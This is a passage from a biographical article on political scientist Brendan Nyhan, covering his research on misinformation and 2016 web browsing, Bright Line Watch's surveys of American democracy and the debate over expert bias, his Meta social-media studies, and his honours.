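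According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, Nyhan held that endorsements from a party's leading figures predict its presidential nominee better than polls do. The usual argument for this is that early polls largely measure who is famous and in the news, while senior politicians know the candidates and can help the ones they favour. Trump polled well and got a great deal of media attention but had little support from the party's leaders. He was a weak candidate by this rule, but he won the nomination and then the presidency.

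The forecast was a reasonable application of the rule, but the rule came from very few cases. Nyhan himself told the same magazine that scholars know "surprisingly little" about the presidency, partly because there had been only 44 presidents to study. There have been even fewer nominations under the modern primary system, which dates from the 1970s. Even if endorsements had predicted most of them, they could still have been a poor basis for dismissing the candidate who was leading the polls.

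In an interview after the election, he conceded that scholars are "certainly not always right" and that 2016 had shown political science "doesn't have all the answers". He did not discuss what had gone wrong with the endorsement rule. He still thought political scientists could help people understand the problems facing American democracy.

Nyhan had also begun to write about threats to democratic norms. He said that he tried to keep his own political views out of his teaching and public work, but that as a political scientist he felt compelled to speak about such threats, such as a candidate questioning the result of an election and threatening to jail his opponent. He was less worried about misinformation, his own specialty, than about some of these threats. In 2017 he helped found Bright Line Watch, which monitors them.

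### Who visited untrustworthy websites in 2016

Another explanation many commentators gave for Trump's victory was "fake news", which at first meant invented or misleading political stories from dubious websites. One such story was that Pope Francis had endorsed Trump. Some of the sites belonged to teenagers in Macedonia who wanted the advertising revenue. Facebook users had shared these stories millions of times, but share counts don't show who read them, and surveys after the election depended on what people remembered or were willing to say.

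Nyhan, Reifler and Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, could do better, partly by luck. Nyhan told Sarlin (2018), in *Did 'fake news' sway the election?*, that they had begun a study of fact-checking before the election, and that it included people's browsing records. The polling firm YouGov had recruited a panel of Americans who agreed to install software that logged the web pages they visited. The three researchers combined the records of 2,525 adults from 7 October to 14 November 2016 with survey answers about which candidate each person supported.

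The two versions of the study used different lists of sites. *Selective Exposure to Misinformation*, a 2018 preprint by Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, counted only sites that had published at least two articles which earlier researchers had identified as fake news, and left out established outlets. *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, the version they published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020, used a broader list of 490 sites that other researchers had classed as unreliable.

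| | Preprint, 2018 | Article, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who visited at least one listed site | 27.4% | 44.3% |
| Listed sites' average share of people's news reading | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| Concentration of visits | 58.9% from the tenth of people with the most conservative reading | 62% from the fifth of people with the most conservative reading |

Both versions used the same browsing records, so the rise from about a quarter of Americans to nearly half comes from the change of list. A figure for exposure therefore means little without its definition. On either list, the sites made up a small part of what people read on average, and a minority of readers accounted for most of the visits. In the 2020 version, the tenth of people with the most conservative reading averaged 91 articles from untrustworthy conservative sites in under six weeks. Guess and his colleagues measured how conservative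 a person's reading was by scoring each site he or she visited by whether liberals or conservatives shared it more on Facebook. Poynter (2018) cautioned that the preprint's concentration figure might partly reflect its list, which could over-represent hoaxers whom fact-checkers had already targeted. The broader list partly answers this concern.

Trump supporters were about twice as likely as Clinton supporters to visit an untrustworthy conservative site (57% versus 28%). The heaviest readers of untrustworthy sites also read a lot of ordinary news. Facebook often led people to untrustworthy articles. It was among the pages visited in the previous 30 seconds for 15% of those articles, compared with 6% of articles on ordinary news sites.

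The findings on fact-checks bear most directly on Nyhan's earlier work. About a quarter of the sample visited a fact-checking site during the period, but they rarely read about the stories that had misled them. Guess and colleagues identified 111 people who had read an article that a fact-checker had specifically debunked, and only three of them had also read the debunking. Researchers in a survey experiment show participants the correction, but almost nobody who needed a particular correction on the web in 2016 came across it, however persuasive it was.

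The study could not determine whether the sites changed the result of the election. Its estimates were so imprecise that they ruled out only very large effects, of ten percentage points or more on support for Trump and nine on turnout, while Trump won the deciding states by less than one point. The Scientific American headline *“Fake News” Web Sites May Not Have a Major Effect on Elections* is therefore more reassuring than the data justify. Nyhan's better argument for a small effect was that the people who read most of this material already strongly preferred one side and were unlikely to change their votes. The study also undercounted exposure because it missed what people saw on their phones or in the Facebook feed itself. Exposure seems to have fallen by 2020. Moore and Dahlke (2023) found less of it during that year's election, although their list of sites was more than three times as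 long.

Nyhan thought that the attention paid to these sites was out of proportion. He told Sarlin that Americans had received "vastly more misinformation from Donald Trump" than from the websites, and added that Clinton's statements had not always been accurate either. The comparison was his own judgment, since the study did not count either candidate's false statements. It is plausible because the sites supplied only a few per cent of the average person's news, while Trump's claims appeared throughout the rest. In 2019 Nyhan wrote an article for Medium titled "Why Fears of Fake News Are Overhyped".

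### The Ford School and the return to Dartmouth

In 2018 Nyhan returned to the University of Michigan as professor of public policy at its Gerald R. Ford School. He also became a faculty associate of the university's Center for Political Studies, and in 2019 he held a courtesy professorship in the School of Information.

He stayed at Michigan for one year, then returned to Dartmouth in 2019 as professor of government. In a statement reprinted in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *News and Notes* (2019), he explained that he and his wife had decided Dartmouth was "the best fit for our family both professionally and personally". He said they had missed their colleagues and the students. He kept an adjunct research post at the Ford School until 2020, and Government 83 resumed that year.

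## Bright Line Watch, the Freedman professorship and honours, 2017 to 2026

In 2017, Nyhan founded Bright Line Watch with his Dartmouth colleague John Carey, Gretchen Helmke of the University of Rochester and Susan Stokes, now at the University of Chicago. The group monitors American democracy by surveying political scientists and the public, and Nyhan helped run it while he moved between Dartmouth and Michigan. In Dartmouth's *Bright Line Watch Stands Sentry on Democracy*, Carey explained that the name came from the question of whether American politics had a bright line, some act that people in both parties would regard as "a bridge too far".

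The project's funders include the Packard Foundation, which gave $200,000. Nyhan and Carey were the project's co-directors in October 2025, according to Dartmouth's *U.S. Democracy Rankings Remain Stable But With a Red Flag* (2025). Undergraduates do some of the work, as they do in Nyhan's seminar, and twelve Dartmouth students helped publish the July 2026 report.

### How the surveys work

Bright Line Watch relies mainly on expert surveys, which ask specialists for ratings or forecasts. For each round it emails about 10,000 political scientists at American universities, and usually 500 to 1,000 reply, according to *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024). This is a large panel for such work. V-Dem, a research consortium that rates democracies around the world, averaged about 11 experts per country in the 2010s. But V-Dem's experts rate the countries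 they know best. Bright Line Watch's respondents come from many subfields, and some do not specialise in the United States.

An outside firm sends the invitations and gives each expert a number, so the organisers can follow a person's answers over several years without learning who it is. They don't ask the experts about their party or demographic background. This protects anonymity but prevents them from adjusting the results if some kinds of scholar reply more often than others. They have also surveyed the public since October 2017. YouGov supplies that sample, 2,750 people in recent rounds, and weights it to match the adult population.

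Both groups rate American democracy from 0, the least democratic, to 100. They also judge how far the country meets particular democratic principles. The 2023 list had 30, including that the legislature can effectively limit executive power, that the government does not interfere with journalists, and that incumbents who lose elections publicly concede. These answers are more informative than the overall score because they show which parts of the system are strong and which are weak. In mid-2023, 90% of experts thought the country mostly or fully met the standard that government statistics be free of political influence, but only 9% thought the same about the standard that electoral districts favour neither party. By July 2026 the list had grown to 37 principles, with additions such as the independence of universities and businesses from government pressure, though the organisers asked the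 experts about only ten.

The experts also estimate the chances of events that would damage democracy, such as the Justice Department prosecuting a leading opposition politician. Their past forecasts have been too pessimistic, so the organisers now also publish a version adjusted for how often such events happened. In December 2025 they brought in outside forecasters through the US Democracy Threat Index, a tournament on the prediction website Metaculus with 39 questions and $10,000 in prizes. By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events the index was tracking for 2025 and 2026 had occurred, including pardons or commutations for at least ten people affiliated with the president.

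Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) compares these forecasts with those of three AI systems. The Metaculus forecasters gave a 7% chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post. Two AI systems put it at 99% and 100% because they had found a recently retired vice admiral who had filed in January to run for Congress. But in four other cases, at least one AI system gave a high probability based on evidence that the organisers thought insufficient.

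### The ratings from 2017 to 2026

According to Bright Line Watch's *Accelerated transgressions in the second Trump presidency* (2025), the experts' mean rating stayed between 61 and 70 from 2017 to 2024. The public's mean rating was lower, at 54 in January 2018. The experts' rating fell sharply at the start of Trump's second term. The first survey of 2025 polled 520 political scientists from 31 January to 10 February, according to Dartmouth's *Jack Andolina, Bright Line Watch presentation on the health of U.S. democracy* (2025). Trump had by then issued a series of executive actions that expanded presidential authority.

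| Survey | Experts' mean rating | Context |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 61 | Lowest of Trump's first term |
| November 2024 | 67 | After his re-election, before he took office |
| February 2025 | 55 | First survey of his second term |
| April 2025 | 53 | Lowest since the surveys began |
| July 2026 | 60 | Highest of his second term to that point |

The 12-point fall between November 2024 and February 2025 was larger than the range of the previous eight years. In Michigan Public's *Hundreds of scholars say U.S. is swiftly heading toward authoritarianism* (2025), Carey called it "a precipitous drop".

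The organisers compared the July 2026 score of 60 with scores that experts had recently given other countries. It was close to those of Mexico (60) and Poland (63) and far below those of the United Kingdom (83) and Canada (88). Experts had given an imaginary "illiberal democracy" 47. About 55% of the experts said the United States had free and fair elections but only moderate checks on those in power, while 41% said it had tilted elections and weak checks. The public's mean rating was 52, with Republicans at 59 and Democrats at 50.

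Bright Line Watch questioned 492 political scientists for its 30th survey in October 2026, before the midterm elections. The organisers thought it urgent to measure confidence in the election system because of concern that the federal government might interfere, or that Trump might again claim fraud.

### Are the experts biased?

A mean rating is an average of opinions, and the experts could all be wrong in the same direction. Liberty Nation's *Experts say democracy is eroding but their bias is showing* bluntly accuses them of this. It mainly cites the survey of December 2025 and January 2026, in which the score was 60, then fell to 56 after American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

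Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) also says that the strike on Venezuela and a large deployment of federal agents to Minnesota might have affected the answers. The organisers therefore ran another survey in February and March, when the score was 57. A passing shock would probably have worn off by then, so the experts seem to have changed their judgment, though this doesn't show whether they were right to do so.

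The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng put the objection more carefully in 2023. They found that expert ratings of democracy around the world had become more negative than objective measures suggested. Would-be autocrats might have become subtler, doing damage that objective measures miss, or heavy press coverage of threats to democracy might have made experts quicker to mark countries down. Little and Meng thought the second explanation, a bias among experts, accounted for at least part of the difference.

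Bergeron-Boutin, Carey, Helmke and Eli Rau replied for the group, with comments from Nyhan. "If there is a problem here, we might be a part of it," they wrote, and they searched their own data for signs of bias. If worried scholars were more likely to take part, people who answered many surveys should have given lower ratings than people who answered one or two, but they did not. If alarming media coverage made experts gloomy, heavy Twitter users should have been gloomier than the rest. In October 2022, the mean rating was 65 among experts who did not use Twitter, 68 among those who used it but seldom posted about democracy, and 66 among those who posted about democracy every week. The experts whom V-Dem had invited to rate countries were not unusually pessimistic either, as they gave 12 of 13 countries higher ratings than other experts did.

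Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledged that all these tests compare some political scientists with others, so they could not detect a change of mood across the whole profession. The researchers therefore also compared the experts with the public. The experts had consistently rated American democracy about ten points higher than the public did, so they do not appear to have been alarmist.

This comparison is weaker than it seems, because members of the public give middling scores to almost every country. Their mean ratings ran only from 18 for North Korea to 59 for Canada, while the experts' ran from 2 to 84. People who give Canada 59 will tend to rate the United States lower than the experts do, regardless of the experts' mood. The gap did not shrink between 2017 and 2023, which is stronger evidence, but those years came before the steep fall of 2025.

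The experts' politics are harder to examine because Bright Line Watch does not ask about them. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues compared the experts' judgments on the 30 principles with those of ordinary partisans. The experts' judgments correlated with Democrats' at about 0.8 throughout. Their correlation with Republicans' was moderate at first, then dropped in late 2019, around Trump's first impeachment, and again after the 2020 election. The researchers concluded that the sample probably leans Democratic, as American academics generally do, but said Democrats might also have been judging more accurately.

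The July 2026 survey has evidence on both sides. Most experts thought it appropriate to make Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico states, a cause associated with Democrats. But when asked to predict the rating in 2032, they expected 72 if a Democrat won the presidency in 2028, 67 if a Republican without Trump's endorsement won, and 49 if a Republican endorsed by Trump won. Evidently they worry much more about Trump than about his party. Their predictions could reflect an accurate view of his conduct or simply dislike of him.

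Bright Line Watch's most awkward finding is that its experts' forecasts are too pessimistic. People who overestimate the chance of bad events may also judge the present too harshly. The organisers can correct a forecast once they know what happened, but they have no such outcome to check a rating of 60 against. The ratings are therefore better evidence of change in democracy than of its exact level. The answers on particular principles are more useful than the ratings because readers can compare them with events.

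Nyhan has pointed to concern about the rule of law outside political science and beyond one party. In early 2026 Bright Line Watch and a project at UCLA's law school surveyed federal judges, elite lawyers and law professors, who judged the rule of law to be at its lowest level in at least a decade. "Experts across the political spectrum see important threats to the rule of law," he said in Dartmouth's *Legal Experts Say Rule of Law Has Hit a 10-Year Low* (2026). Agreement from another profession supports that concern, but this was the first such survey, so the ten-year comparison depends on how respondents now judge the past, which can change. In July 2026, Democrats among the public rated American democracy in 2017 at 63, whereas Democrats surveyed in 2017 had rated it at 56.

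### The statement to the January 6 committee

The surveys of the public are useful because they record what people believed before and after an event. On 28 March 2022 the four founders used them in written testimony to the House committee investigating the attack on the Capitol by Trump's supporters on 6 January 2021. *The Destructive Effects of President Trump’s Effort to Overturn the 2020 Election* (Carey, Helmke and colleagues, 2022) reports that in October 2020, 56% of people who approved of Trump were confident that the national vote count would be accurate. That share fell to 28% after he lost and alleged fraud. Among people who disapproved of him, confidence rose from 61% to 88%. Voters on the losing side usually lose some confidence in an election, but this divergence was far larger than normal.

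The founders also reported an experiment on how such beliefs affect politicians, in which respondents chose between pairs of imaginary Republican candidates who differed in race, gender and policy positions. Republicans were 11 percentage points less likely to choose a candidate who supported certifying the 2020 result than one who opposed it, and 30 points less likely to choose one who backed Trump's second impeachment. A repeat in June 2021 gave the same results. Carey and colleagues argued that Republican politicians therefore had an incentive to repeat the false claims, an argument close to Nyhan's 2021 explanation of why misperceptions last.

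Surveys before and after an election cannot prove that Trump's statements caused the change. Nyhan also signed a second statement, on this question, with Katherine Clayton and four other researchers. Just Security's *Introduction to Expert Statements on Democracy and Political Violence* lists it as "President Trump's Rhetoric Undermined Confidence in Elections Among His Supporters". In 2021 the same six had published a survey experiment in which some respondents read Trump's attacks on the election's legitimacy. Reading them reduced trust in elections among people who approved of him, but had no measurable effect on support for political violence. The committee's staff received dozens of expert statements and cited only some of them in its hearings and final report.

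### The Freedman chair and research on social media

Nyhan has been the James O. Freedman Presidential Professor since 2021. The chair is named after Dartmouth's president from 1987 to 1998. Nyhan also holds his regular post, and Dartmouth lists him under both titles.

His largest recent project was a set of studies of the 2020 election with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Nyhan's CV lists eight articles from it, published between 2023 and 2026. "Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing", which he co-led and which appeared in *Nature* in 2023, tested the fear that social media traps people among those who agree with them. In Meta's data, friends, pages and groups with similar politics supplied most of what American users saw, though little of it was news or politics. The researchers then ran an experiment with 23,377 consenting users. For three months around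 the election, they cut content from like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of a randomly chosen group. These people saw more from sources on the other side and less uncivil language, but there was no detectable change in any of eight measures of attitudes, including hostility to the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Unlike the laboratory-style experiments of Nyhan's early career, the study used real feeds and a large sample. It could not show what years of like-minded content do, or what would happen if Meta changed everyone's feed at once.

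In 2024 Nyhan, Ceren Budak, David Rothschild, Emily Thorson and Duncan Watts drew on research of this kind in a *Nature* article, "Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation". They argued that commentators are commonly wrong to think that the average person sees a great deal of false content, that algorithms are mainly responsible for it, and that social media is a primary cause of wider problems such as polarisation. They wrote that the evidence shows low average exposure and heavy use by a small fringe who want such material, the pattern Nyhan had helped to find in website visits from 2016. Because low average exposure can hide serious danger within a small group, they wanted platforms held accountable for what that group sees, and more data for outside researchers. They also warned that most of the evidence came from the United States and Western Europe, and that the harm might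 be worse elsewhere.

Nyhan chaired a task force on AI and political science in 2025 and 2026. In 2026 he also gave a talk on whether personalised conversations with an AI system can affect people's confidence in elections. The talk extended his work on corrections, as his earlier experiments used fixed texts.

### Honours

Nyhan's main honours recognise his research as a whole.

| Year | Honour | Awarding body | What it recognises |
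|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Emerging Scholar Award | American Political Science Association's section on elections, public opinion and voting behaviour | The top scholar in the field within ten years of the doctorate |
| 2018 | Andrew Carnegie Fellowship | Carnegie Corporation of New York | Promising research in the humanities and social sciences |
| 2019 | Belfer Fellowship | Anti-Defamation League | Work on online hate and extremism |
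| 2022 | Guggenheim Fellowship | John Simon Guggenheim Memorial Foundation | Past achievement and future promise |
| 2023 | Elected member | American Academy of Arts and Sciences | Distinction in a scholarly field or profession |

Nyhan received the Entman Award in 2026. Two articles he co-wrote have also won prizes from sections of the American Political Science Association. In 2023 the experimental research section honoured a study of self-affirmation, the idea that people who first reflect on their own values will be less defensive about politics. The study's subtitle, "An Oversold Solution?", suggests that the benefits have been overstated. In 2024 the political networks section chose an article, from the Meta project, on how far liberals and conservatives see different political news on Facebook. Wikipedia credits Nyhan with a 2015 prize for public interest communications, but his CV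 lists him only as a finalist.
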